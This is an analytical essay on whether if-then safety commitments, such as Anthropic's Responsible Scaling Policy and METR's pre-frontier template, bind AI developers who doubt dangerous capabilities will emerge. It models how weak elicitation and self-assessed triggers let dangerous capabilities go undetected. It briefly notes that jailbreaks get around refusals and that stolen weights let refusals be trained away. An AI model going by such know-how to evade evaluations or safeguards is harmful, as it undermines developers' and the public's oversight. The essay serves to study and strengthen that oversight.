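# Can capability-triggered safety commitments protect an AI developer that expects no dangerous capabilities?

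## What the commitments promise to a developer that expects no danger

A capability-triggered commitment, often called an if-then commitment, is an AI developer's promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay the model if they are not. X is an ability that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. Y is usually a mix of limits on what users can get out of the model and security against theft. A developer publishes these promises in a safety framework, along with its thresholds, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

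The commitments are deliberately written as if-then promises so that AI company leaders who disagree about whether dangerous capabilities are close can sign similar texts. It is less clear that such a promise has any effect on a developer whose leaders expect its models not to reach dangerous capabilities, or not for a long time. Those leaders also set the thresholds, pay for the tests and read the results.

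### A worked example

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, works through one such promise in detail. The triggering capability is interactive advice good enough to give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a chemical or biological one. He roughly describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and suggests that a "substantial" chance might mean better than one in ten.

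If a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. The developer may also store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy or keep the model. The storage rule is needed because anyone who holds the weights can train away the model's refusals. The rule about users is hard to meet because people keep finding jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get around refusals. Nobody had a dependable answer to either problem in 2024, so Karnofsky expects a developer would probably have to pause further development once it saw warning signs.

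The idea was about a year old when Karnofsky wrote. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had developed it in 2023 with him and others, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind by mid-2024. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. According to Anthropic (2026), governments have started to require such documents under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice. Companies also keep revising their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February 2026 version its most significant update yet.

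### From threshold to safeguard

Six steps lie between the "if" and the "then", and under a voluntary framework people at the company take all of them.

Capability-triggered commitments begin by defining a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards are required. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes criteria for choosing these capabilities. There should be a threat model, meaning a plausible account of how the capability leads to harm. The possible damage should be very large, with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. The safeguards should be hard enough to need preparation, and the description of the capability should be concrete enough to guide the design of a test. The capability should also be one that might emerge fairly soon. This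 criterion sensibly keeps the list short, but it depends on a forecast, so leaders who expect nothing dangerous soon could apply it in good faith and set very few thresholds.

A case from April 2026 shows the effect of a missing threshold, although the company without one takes the danger seriously. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from that month. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a cyberattack exercise in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI rated the model High on its own scale, introduced safeguards and started a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, but this triggered nothing under Anthropic's framework, which had no threshold for cyberattacks.

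Once a threshold is set, the developer has to decide which models need a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model could help cause severe harm. Thorough tests are slow and expensive, so companies write rules about when to run them. Anthropic's 2025 rule, which METR quotes, called for a full assessment after a fourfold advance in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months' worth of other improvements. OpenAI's framework covers any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, so someone has to judge what is plausible.

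The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance in a test through prompts, tools, further training and computing time. A model that looks harmless under a plain prompt may still be dangerous, and someone who steals the weights will try more than plain prompts. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus did worse than its predecessor on some experimental tests of biological design. Anthropic suspected, in a passage that Karnofsky quotes, that it had failed to draw out what the model could do. The effort a developer puts into elicitation largely determines a test's sensitivity, the probability that it detects a capability that is present.

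The scores are hard to interpret because nobody can run the experiment that would settle Karnofsky's example, which is to give novices a model and basic equipment and ask them to make a weapon. Developers use easier tasks instead, such as exam questions or laboratory work with a harmless microbe. A model that fails an easy task, after a serious attempt at elicitation, very likely lacks the harder capability. A pass is much weaker evidence, since the model may have memorised similar questions. Developers therefore set alert thresholds, which are lower test scores that indicate a capability threshold may be near and leave a safety margin before it. In its 2023 framework, Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold margin, so that training could continue while the tests ran.

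The most cautious way to read an unclear result is a rule-out standard, which applies safeguards unless the developer can show that the capability is absent. Several companies took a similar approach in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), they released new models with additional safeguards when they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

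Someone must then declare whether the model has reached the threshold. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Such a rule is a self-assessed trigger, meaning that the party the rule would burden also decides whether its condition holds. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies self-reporting, with no outside verification, as the only accountability mechanism behind the voluntary commitments.

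The developer acts only after all this, by adding safeguards or holding the model back. In its first framework, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. *Silent Revision* (2026) reproduces that wording and later changes. By 2025, the framework also let the chief executive and a designated officer approve quicker interim measures if these gave the same level of assurance.

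### Why doubters were supposed to sign

As early as September 2023, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* presented the policies as attractive both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it "too early to worry". METR argued that both groups should welcome a rule that halts development where tests find dangerous capabilities and lets it continue where they do not, provided the evaluations are sufficiently accurate.

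A year later, Karnofsky described the promise as a compromise. People who expect the weapons capability soon will expect the promise to bring important safeguards soon, while those who think the capability will take a very long time, if it comes at all, can expect the promise "to amount to little beyond running evaluations".

Let *t* be the cost of testing, *s* the cost of the safeguards and any delay, and *p* the probability that a leader gives to the capability appearing. Signing then has an expected cost of about *t* + *ps*. For a leader who puts *p* near zero, this is roughly *t*, even if *s* is enormous. That gives the leader a reason to agree to testing, but little reason to spend enough to do it well, and METR's condition depends on the elicitation that this spending pays for.

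METR and Karnofsky both acknowledged other weak points. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. Karnofsky thought that long-run success would probably depend on qualified outside auditors and on law, and that testers would probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. He also disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure through her to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

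Karnofsky, by then working at Anthropic, had changed his mind about some of this when he wrote *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He now thinks METR's original text overestimated how well evaluations would inform the world about risk. He sees a wide "grey zone" in which a developer can show neither that risk is low nor that it is high. His example is Anthropic, which turned on stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic says this is partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. A leader who started out worried will probably treat the grey zone as grounds for caution, but a doubter can reasonably say of the same results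 that nobody has demonstrated any danger.

Karnofsky also says that these policies get most of their effect from some people inside the company taking them seriously. If a company has little interest in reducing risk and signed to look good, he expects the commitment to do almost nothing and the company to drop it once it would clearly restrict it. This comes close to conceding that the commitments fail when the signatory is insincere. It is less clear how his view applies to a sincere sceptic, who would honour the promise if a convincing result arrived but does not expect one.

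### Four kinds of doubt

Doubters do not all doubt the same thing, and it matters for testing which doubt they have.

A developer that believes it is far behind the leaders can still be very worried about AI. It expects its model to score well below models that others have already tested, which it can check with little effort on ordinary benchmarks, and it expects that fuller testing can wait until the gap closes. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft template for developers in this position. Being behind is reassuring only as long as the leading models are themselves clearly below the threshold. Once leading companies could no longer rule out that their models could help with biological weapons, as happened in 2025, a company a year behind them could expect to face the same question about a year later.

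The belief that this technology will never develop dangerous capabilities is much stronger. It implies that every test of this model and its successors will come back negative, however hard the testers try. To a leader who holds this belief, thorough elicitation looks like a waste of money, and a high score looks like a fault in the test, which it sometimes is because the model may have memorised the answers. Such a leader can easily make very strict promises on paper, because they never expect to have to halt development. Strict wording is therefore poor evidence of what a company's leaders expect. A single well-made test could at least refute the belief, if the company pays for one.

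Other leaders think that the capability will come, but not soon. They expect a run of negative test results before a positive one, so they see sense in testing at intervals and putting off most of the spending on safeguards. Karnofsky recommends roughly this kind of planning: a company that expects the capability in N years should staff its teams so that the protections are ready by then. This plan depends on N, which nobody knows. Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. The danger for these leaders is a capability surprise, in which a capability arrives earlier than the developer or forecasters expected, or in a different form. Their tests might well detect it, but their safeguards would not be ready. Keeping the promise would then mean holding the model back until the safeguards were built, a delay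 they had not planned for.

Other leaders accept that a model may acquire the capability but deny that it would cause the harm, and they have a case. Karnofsky himself grants that tight control of key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, could make such weapons infeasible to produce even with expert advice. In his later piece, he notes a gap between passing tests in a controlled setting and raising risk in the world. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule", because two equally capable models can deserve different treatment if users have other ways to get the same help, or if defences differ.

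If this doubt is right, the model may pass its capability tests, but the pass will settle little. The evidence that would count is whether novices get further with the model than with a search engine, or whether novices with a human expert on call get anywhere at all. Karnofsky describes experiments of the second kind and notes that they might show whether the threat model is sound. The same concern can arise when a company writes its threshold. In the passages that METR quotes, Meta's framework calls for halting development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and the company cannot mitigate the risk. To apply that test, Meta has to judge what attackers could do both with and without the model.

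Karnofsky's compromise does not cover this last group. It requires people to agree that certain capabilities would call for certain safeguards, but lets them disagree about whether and when those capabilities will arrive. Leaders who think the capability is harmless in practice don't accept that it calls for the safeguards, and a more sensitive capability test would give them no reason to change their minds.

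## Theory: how a leader's expectations can affect whether the trigger fires

Whether a model can guide a novice through making a weapon doesn't depend on what anyone predicted. A promise triggered by that capability should therefore bind people who doubt it will appear as tightly as people who worry that it will. This is the basis for the hope that doubters can sign in good faith, and it is why Karnofsky could offer the promise to both groups as a compromise.

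Whether a model has a dangerous capability is a matter of fact, but a company can act only on what its own people conclude about it. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, an online discussion of these policies, one participant objects that reality alone settles what a developer can handle safely, so a policy can only record what the developer thinks it can handle. The objection also applies to individual models, because even if a framework names the right capability, the developer has only an opinion, well or badly founded, about whether its latest model has it.

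### Where belief enters

Suppose that a model does have the capability and that the framework contains a threshold for it. The developer must still run the full test, draw out the capability during the test, and declare that the model has crossed the threshold. So:

*P*(trigger fires | capability present) = *P*(full test run) × *P*(elicitation suffices) × *P*(crossing declared)

Each probability assumes that the step before it went well. The middle one is the sensitivity of the test.

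Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the values here are only illustrative. Suppose a worried developer and a doubting developer have signed the same commitment and are testing identical models. The worried developer runs the full test with probability 0.95. If it does, it works hard enough to bring out the capability with probability 0.9, and when the test finds the capability, it declares the crossing with probability 0.9. The trigger therefore fires with probability 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77. For the doubting developer, the same three probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, so the trigger fires with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.18.

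The doubter's total is low because its three numbers multiply, even though none of them looks shockingly low by itself. This also limits what any one reform can do. If the doubter ran the full test as often as the worried developer, the total would rise only to 0.33. Better elicitation alone would bring it to 0.32, and a more honest reading alone to 0.23. Fixing both the testing and the elicitation would bring it to 0.60.

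A trigger that fails to fire on one model may still fire on a later one. If the doubter's chances were independent from one model to the next, the trigger would have about a 62% chance of firing at least once in five capable models. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because the same leaders would set the same budget each time. And if the trigger fired only on the fifth model, four dangerous models might already be in use.

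The formula covers only the steps up to the declaration. A critic commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that what mattered most at Anthropic was whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea, since they could change the policy if they did not. Karnofsky replies in the same thread that when he wrote about if-then commitments, he always expected them to work through government policy, and he usually discussed escape clauses as well. If the critic is right, the formula needs a fourth probability, that the developer keeps its promise once doing so becomes difficult, and the leaders' beliefs affect that one too.

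### What a test is worth to someone who expects it to find nothing

A sincere leader who calculates correctly can arrive at the doubter's low numbers, so those numbers aren't necessarily a sign of bad faith.

Let *p* be the leader's credence, the probability that he or she gives to the model having the capability. Say that a thorough test costs 1 unit, has a sensitivity of 0.9, and averts a loss of 50 whenever it catches the capability. If we ignore false alarms, the test pays when

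*p* × 0.9 × 50 > 1,

which means when *p* exceeds 1/45, or about 2.2%. A leader at 10% expects 4.5 units of benefit for the 1 unit spent. A leader at 1% expects 0.45 and would do better to keep the money.

False alarms make the test less attractive. If one in twenty harmless models sets off the alarm, and each false alarm causes a loss of 20 units through needless safeguards and delay, the break-even credence rises from 2.2% to about 4.3%.

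A company could also use a lighter test, such as one that costs 0.2 units and has a sensitivity of 0.3. If we again ignore false alarms, this test is worthwhile for a leader who puts the chance of dangerous capabilities above 1.3%. Upgrading to the thorough test costs another 0.8 units and is worthwhile only above 2.7%, so a leader at 2% should choose the light test. The company can then truthfully announce that it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and readers would have trouble distinguishing it from a company that tests them well.

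Whether a test is worth its cost depends on whose losses the leader counts. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $100 billion in damage, the larger of the two sums in Karnofsky's criteria for tripwires, and a thorough test costs $10 million. If the leader counts everyone's losses, the test is worthwhile at any credence above about 0.011%, and very few doubters are below that. If the leader counts only the company's losses, and the company expects to bear a hundredth of the damage, the threshold rises to 1.1%. For a leader whose credence is 0.5%, the test is therefore worth its cost to the public but not to the shareholders.

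These calculations assume, too optimistically, that a company can get a test on the day it wants one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that designing a relevant set of tests takes an enormous amount of threat modelling. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) adds that the longer a developer puts off building good tests, the more it has to invest in a shorter time to have even a moderate chance of detecting danger. A leader who doubts that dangerous capabilities will appear, and plans to start testing properly once there is reason to worry, may be unable to get good tests in time.

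### What a clean result is worth

The light test would do less harm if everyone discounted its results properly. How much to discount them depends partly on the test's specificity, which is the probability that it comes back negative when the capability is absent.

Suppose that 5% of 10,000 models have the capability, and that tests for it have a specificity of 0.95. A light test, with a sensitivity of 0.3, misses 350 of the 500 capable models and correctly clears 9,025 of the 9,500 harmless ones. Of the 9,375 models with a clean result, 3.7% have the capability, about a quarter less than the original 5%. A thorough test, with a sensitivity of 0.9, misses only 50 capable models, so the figure falls to 50 in 9,075, or 0.55%, about a ninth of the original. A leader who ran the light test but believes it was thorough will put the probability at 0.55% when it should be 3.7%, an underestimate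 by a factor of almost seven.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much one result can change belief under a fixed testing budget. For harms that occur often enough, a benchmark of modest size can support a claim of safety, and a result with no failures is then stronger evidence than a single failure would be. No fixed benchmark of feasible size can support such a claim for rare harms. For example, a model that gives a harmful answer once in 100 tries has only about a 5% chance of giving 300 clean answers in a row. A model that does so once in 100,000 tries would be expected to give 300 clean answers, so that result provides almost no evidence about harms that rare. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude short of what rare, catastrophic ones require.

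### How weak tests confirm the doubt that made them weak

Suppose a leader who starts at 5% runs the light test on one model after another and takes each clean result at face value. The leader's credence falls to 3.7%, then 2.8%, then 2.1%, which is below the 2.2% threshold under which even the thorough test is not worth running. The leader's initial doubt led to a weak test, and the clean results from that test increased the doubt.

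This leader has made two mistakes. The first is treating results from the same weak test as independent. If poor prompts failed to bring out the capability in the first model, they will probably fail with the next one, so the second and third clean results add little evidence. The second is starting each generation with the same credence that the capability is present. That credence should rise, because each new model is usually more capable than the last. Both mistakes are easy to make when the company's records show a series of negative results and no sign of anything missed.

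A leader who starts at 1% can get stuck in the loop without making a mistake. By that leader's own calculation, the thorough test is never worth running, so the leader never sees the evidence that might change their mind. This version of the loop seems more troubling to me because better statistics would not break it.

Bova and colleagues describe something similar for AI testing as a whole. If nobody sees systems approaching a danger threshold, people may underinvest in tests, or even speed up development, "under the false security of seeing little evidence that the danger threshold is near". Their formal model gives an idea of how much this could matter. It puts danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and assigns each point *u* on the scale a detection rate *r*(*u*). If a model's true level of danger is *y* and the threshold is *y*\*, the probability of missing the crossing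 altogether is

exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*.

So only tests for dangers above the threshold help detect a crossing. They simulate two testing programmes. In the weaker one, the detection rate is the same along the whole scale, and the chance of never noticing the crossing is just under 10%. If the rate drops to 0.1 beyond level 6, as it might if evaluators lacked the resources to write harder tests, that chance rises to 40%. (An initial rate of 0.5 per unit reproduces both percentages.) A programme with four times that initial rate still misses only about 10% of crossings after the same drop, because it tests so heavily just above the threshold. But if the threshold lies beyond the point where the rate drops, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

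A developer that doubts dangerous capabilities will emerge is likely to end up with this kind of gap. It has an obvious use for tests of what its current models can do, but little reason to pay for tests of abilities it expects no model to have. The figures are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues concede that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. For instance, they put all danger on a single scale and leave out false positives. But thorough testing below the threshold is no substitute for tests above it, and that result does not depend on the exact numbers.

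### Two premises behind capability testing

The problems described so far come from tests that could have been done better. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that even good tests depend on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that a model that shows no sign of a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. The second is that evaluators will see precursors (weaker or partial forms of the capability) before the dangerous form arrives. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that is very pessimistic about advanced AI.

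Failing to find a capability in a test doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because a test can only establish a lower bound on what the model can do. The model may have failed only because of poor elicitation, and there is no principled method for telling whether that happened. Better software around the same model has sometimes turned a poor score into a very good one.

They do allow an exception for misuse by people. In that case, testers don't have to find everything a model could do, only be better at finding it than the attackers are. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, especially if they can retrain the model and work with versions that have no safety training, but they may not outdo a state with large resources. The exception also requires the company to keep the weights secure, since an attacker who steals them gets the same advantages. This is a fair defence of serious testing,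 but it doesn't justify a light test by a developer that doubts its model has dangerous capabilities, because a determined attacker can find more than an afternoon of plain prompting would.

The premise about precursors matters because companies test at intervals and rely on safety margins to cover the time between tests. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability may be smaller than expected, so that a model gains both between tests. Or one underlying improvement may produce both at once, with no warning period. More frequent testing helps when the gap is small, so a doubter who tests rarely is more exposed to that risk. It doesn't help when both capabilities arrive together, and in that case worried developers are as exposed as doubters.

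Defenders of capability-triggered commitments can reasonably reply that a warning system only has to catch most dangerous models early enough, not certify models as safe. More sensitive tests can raise the share caught, so the problem looks more like one of engineering than a flaw in the idea. Barnett and Thiergart also grant that, for misuse, a thorough test before release can still catch a capability that appeared without warning.

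Another reply is that experience accumulates across developers. If several leading companies have found a dangerous capability, spent years studying it and held back their models, a company that says its own similar model is fine will face a lot of scrutiny. This may be the most important reply for the doubting developer, because it relies on evidence that the company's executives did not fund and can't easily dismiss. It works best for a company that is behind its competitors. At the frontier there may be no one ahead to learn from, and companies that copy each other's tests will tend to miss the same things.

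### Reading a positive result

Suppose the doubter does run a good test, and it comes back positive. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, a leader who saw a 30% chance of the capability before the test should now be about 89% sure that the model has it, while one who saw a 1% chance should be about 15% sure. Both have reasoned correctly from the same score. The worried leader will declare that the model has crossed the threshold, while the doubter will conclude that the result is probably a false positive and ask for it to be checked again.

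A second positive result, from a test with different weaknesses, would raise the same leader's estimate from 15% to about 77%. So more evidence can persuade an honest doubter, provided that the company pays for the second test and designs it to find out whether the model has the dangerous capability.

Motivated reasoning may keep the trigger from firing. Bova and colleagues list it among the barriers to effective testing. People dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal, particularly when a deadline is close. New tests they build to justify it can then distort the estimate of danger.

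Worried companies face this pressure too. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. Crossing the next thresholds would have obliged the company to slow down or pause, a heavy burden that in his view would have brought little public benefit. He does not think that the company made unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund also write that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached higher thresholds, because the consequences were so burdensome. The 0.9 that I gave the worried developer for this step may therefore be too high. But a worried leader has at least some fear to weigh against the commercial pressure. A doubter's commercial interest and sincere belief both favor declaring that the capabilities are absent, and it must be hard even for the leader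 to tell which of them is driving the decision.

A company can take some of the judgement out of this step by tying the safeguards to the test score. If the framework requires safeguards at a score of 60, they apply even if the leader thinks the score was a fluke. Barnett and Thiergart recommend a strict version, in which a developer halts once an evaluation triggers and resumes only with a more principled case for safety. They want these red lines set much lower than would be necessary if the tests were reliable, and they expect companies to face pressure to find quick fixes or to argue that the science is too young to justify stopping. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and a person who doubts the danger may set it high.

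### Acting on proof, or acting until there is disproof

If a rule requires safeguards only after a test proves the capability, no safeguards follow when the company skips the test, runs it badly or misreads the result. The rule-out standard keeps safeguards in place by default, including when the test is skipped or inconclusive.

In an invented example, 5 of 100 models have the capability. A test can show that a model has the capability, rule it out, or be inconclusive. Thorough testing finds the capability in 2 of the 5 models that have it and is inconclusive for the other 3. It rules out the capability in 65 of the 95 models that lack it and is inconclusive for the other 30. Light testing finds the capability in only 1 model and rules it out in only 20.

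| Testing and rule | Capable models without safeguards (of 5) | Harmless models with safeguards (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough, act on proof | 3 | 0 |
| Light, act on proof | 4 | 0 |
| Thorough, rule-out standard | 0 | 30 |
| Light, rule-out standard | 0 | 75 |

If the company adds safeguards only when tests prove a model dangerous, light testing saves it money and exposes the public to more risk. Under the rule-out standard, light testing leaves the company with 45 more harmless models to safeguard. A doubter who is sure the models are harmless then has a commercial reason to pay for good tests, since the company can avoid the safeguards only by testing well. This is the only change discussed here that makes the doubter's own belief a reason to test well.

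The rule-out standard produces many false alarms. With thorough testing, it puts safeguards on 33 more models than the rule of acting on proof, and only 3 of those models have the capability. This is worthwhile only if the harm averted per capable model is more than 11 times the cost of protecting one model. In 2023, METR worried that tests might not reliably catch early warnings without constant false alarms. False alarms are likely because passing an easier task is weak evidence of danger, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes, citing the researcher Luca Righetti.

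Besides money, the safeguards take staff effort. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says that making Anthropic's models resistant to jailbreaks on weapons topics required teams across the company to build filters into its products, keep them running cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and rule on requests for exemptions. He thinks the policy achieved a level of protection that the company would not otherwise have reached, but he remains "pretty uncertain" whether it was worth all the effort. He also fears that a company that slowed down on its own, without being able to show that the risk was high, would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm.

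According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. If no test can clear a model, the rule-out standard requires safeguards for every model to which it applies, and the company loses its commercial reason to test well. This is worse for a leader who doubts that dangerous capabilities will appear, who could fairly complain that the company has been asked to prove a negative with tests that cannot prove it.

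The other problem is that whether a capability counts as "ruled out" depends on who has to be convinced. Suppose the term means a probability below 1%. A leader who starts at 5% needs the thorough test, because a clean result on the light one lowers the probability only to 3.7%. A leader who starts at 1% can run the light test, lower the probability to 0.74%, and honestly report that the company has ruled out the capability. This definition therefore makes the outcome depend on the leader's initial belief again. To prevent this, the framework would have to specify how good a test must be before a clean result counts, or make someone other than the company's leaders the judge of what the result shows.

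### When light testing is reasonable

A doubter can accept most of this and still defend light testing. People test in proportion to their suspicion, which is why nobody runs a randomised trial on the dangers of a spelling checker. If 0.1% really is the right credence, the thorough test in the earlier example returns 0.045 units of benefit for each unit spent, and about 98% of its positive results would be false. The company might prevent more harm by spending the money on ordinary security. Karnofsky is not a doubter, but he reasons in a similar way in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", and he warns that burdensome measures with small benefits lead staff to follow the letter of a policy instead of its spirit, and eventually produce a backlash against safety work.

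I find this reply strong when the low credence has a good basis. The best basis is evidence from outside the company's own light tests. A developer far behind the frontier has such evidence as long as thorough tests of the leading models find no dangerous capabilities, and it may need only a light test of its own. A string of clean results from weak tests is a poor basis, for the reasons given above. A general conviction that the technology is overrated is also a poor basis, unless the people who hold it have forecast well in the past.

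Light testing is also easier to defend if the company prepares to be wrong. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current level of capability and tests for more severe dangers, so that some hard tests exist before anyone needs them. When progress looks slow and no threshold seems near, they suggest that evaluators write down beforehand what results they would expect if current estimates were right and if they were too low. A doubter who has specified in advance which score would be a surprise will find it harder to explain that score away.

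Leaders should also allow for the chance that their doubt is mistaken. Suppose a leader thinks the right figure is 1%, but colleagues say 10%. If the leader gives the colleagues a 20% chance of being right, the combined credence is 2.8%, which is above the 2.2% at which the thorough test becomes worthwhile. Skipping that test would make sense only if the leader were more than 86% sure that the colleagues are wrong.

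## What published frameworks say about when to test and where the threshold lies

A framework can reduce the influence of a leader's doubts about dangerous capabilities by fixing in advance when a full test is due and which results count as crossing the threshold. Published frameworks vary widely in how much of this they fix. Most still leave room for the leader's opinion somewhere, often in a subordinate clause.

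### A template for developers behind the frontier

METR wrote its pre-frontier template for companies that have some reason to expect tests to find no dangerous capabilities. A company that adopts it runs only inexpensive tests as long as three conditions hold. First, its models must score below a general capability threshold, set below the results of the leading models of early 2024 on ordinary benchmarks. Second, they must score well below those leading models, and below human experts, on inexpensive benchmarks for worrying skills. Third, the company must not have trained them specially on chemical or biological data. If any condition fails, the company begins full testing and adopts safeguards that match the results.

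METR's template is strict in that a single high score is enough to require full tests, but it lets the developer choose the threshold scores. One of its example benchmarks is ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures. METR lists reference scores of 79% for human experts, 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4% for GPT-4o, and wants the threshold set significantly below them. A company worried about dangerous capabilities might choose 40%, while one that doubts they will appear might choose 52%. A model that scored 48% would get full tests at the first company and none at the second, and both could say that they had followed the template.

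By late 2026, a new general-purpose model that scored below GPT-4o would be weak, so a company that kept METR's early-2024 reference points would probably go straight to full testing. To avoid that, a company could raise the scores that trigger full testing. The template allows new scores and new benchmarks if a committee approves them two weeks ahead and the company publishes the change.

METR's template also exempts the company from testing for dangerous capabilities when there is already "strong reason to think" that its models lack them. This is sensible when a model is generally weaker than one that someone has already tested, a comparison that METR allows elsewhere in the template. But METR does not say who decides whether a reason is strong. A leader convinced that language models can't do real laboratory work would believe they had a strong reason to skip the test on every model the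 company builds.

Other parts of the template are stricter. Before a larger training run, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the next model will not cross a threshold for which safeguards are missing. A third party must approve it. After a full test, a committee and an outside organisation decide which capabilities the company can rule out. The company must apply the safeguards or halt if it lacks reasonably strong evidence that a capability is absent, which is a version of the rule-out standard. A company that adopted all of this would eventually have to show its "strong reason" to an outsider. But METR invites companies to customise the draft, and a company that kept the exemption but removed the outside review would have a much weaker document that looked quite similar.

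### How long a test result stays current

Once a company has left the less demanding testing regime, METR's template has it repeat the full test for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one fully tested, and at least every six months. These terms are close to Anthropic's 2025 rule.

Which rule acts first depends on how fast the company is moving. If effective compute multiplies by *g* each year, the number of months until it has quadrupled is

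12 × ln 4 / ln *g*.

If growth is tenfold per year, this comes to about 7.2 months, so the six-month rule applies first, when the model has advanced by a factor of 3.2. The tenfold rate is an illustrative assumption, and the result is sensitive to it.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Months until a fourfold rise | Growth after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 12.0 | 2.0× |
| 10× | 7.2 | 3.2× |
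| 16× | 6.0 | 4.0× |
| 30× | 4.9 | 5.5× |
| 100× | 3.6 | 10× |

If effective compute grows more than sixteenfold a year, the compute rule should trigger a test before the six-month rule does, provided the company knows how fast it is growing. But effective compute is an estimate. Chips and hours are easy to count, but someone also has to judge how much the algorithms have improved. Suppose a company believes its effective compute is growing tenfold a year when the true figure is thirtyfold. It expects to reach the fourfold mark after seven months, so it waits for the six-month test, by which time its effective compute has grown 5.5-fold. A leader who thinks the field is stalling is more likely than others to make this mistake.

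The calendar rule is cruder than the compute rule, but its test date doesn't depend on anyone's view of AI progress. That is a large advantage for a developer that doubts dangerous capabilities will appear, and would be a reason to keep a calendar rule even where the compute rule looks more scientific.

The sixfold safety margin in Anthropic's first framework had to cover the testing period as well as the interval between tests. With six months between tests and two months to run one, a company growing tenfold a year grows 4.6-fold before it has the new result, which is within the margin. At thirtyfold annual growth, it grows 9.7-fold. Growth above roughly fifteenfold a year exceeds the margin, so a company that forecast tenfold growth would reach the limit if actual growth were 50% higher.

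Anthropic found this hard in practice. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its policy, the company reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, because its techniques could not support confident predictions. It relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It had also finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it responded by lengthening the interval to six months so that staff would not rush the elicitation. At tenfold yearly growth, this lets a model advance by a factor of 3.2 between tests instead of 1.8. The reason is decent, since a rushed test can easily miss a capability and a better test may justify a delay. But a developer that expects no dangerous capabilities could use the same reason to justify an interval of any length.

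Both of METR's rules for repeating tests also assume fairly smooth growth. A company that trains one large model a year may jump tenfold in a single step, and it will have no test results from partway through that jump unless it tests unfinished versions during training. This is why the template calls for a safety case before training starts. But the safety case is a forecast, and a leader who doesn't expect dangerous capabilities will find it easy to write.

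### Alert thresholds at Google

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026), which Google DeepMind started, ties testing to events. Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. A later version of that model needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if Google also believes that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

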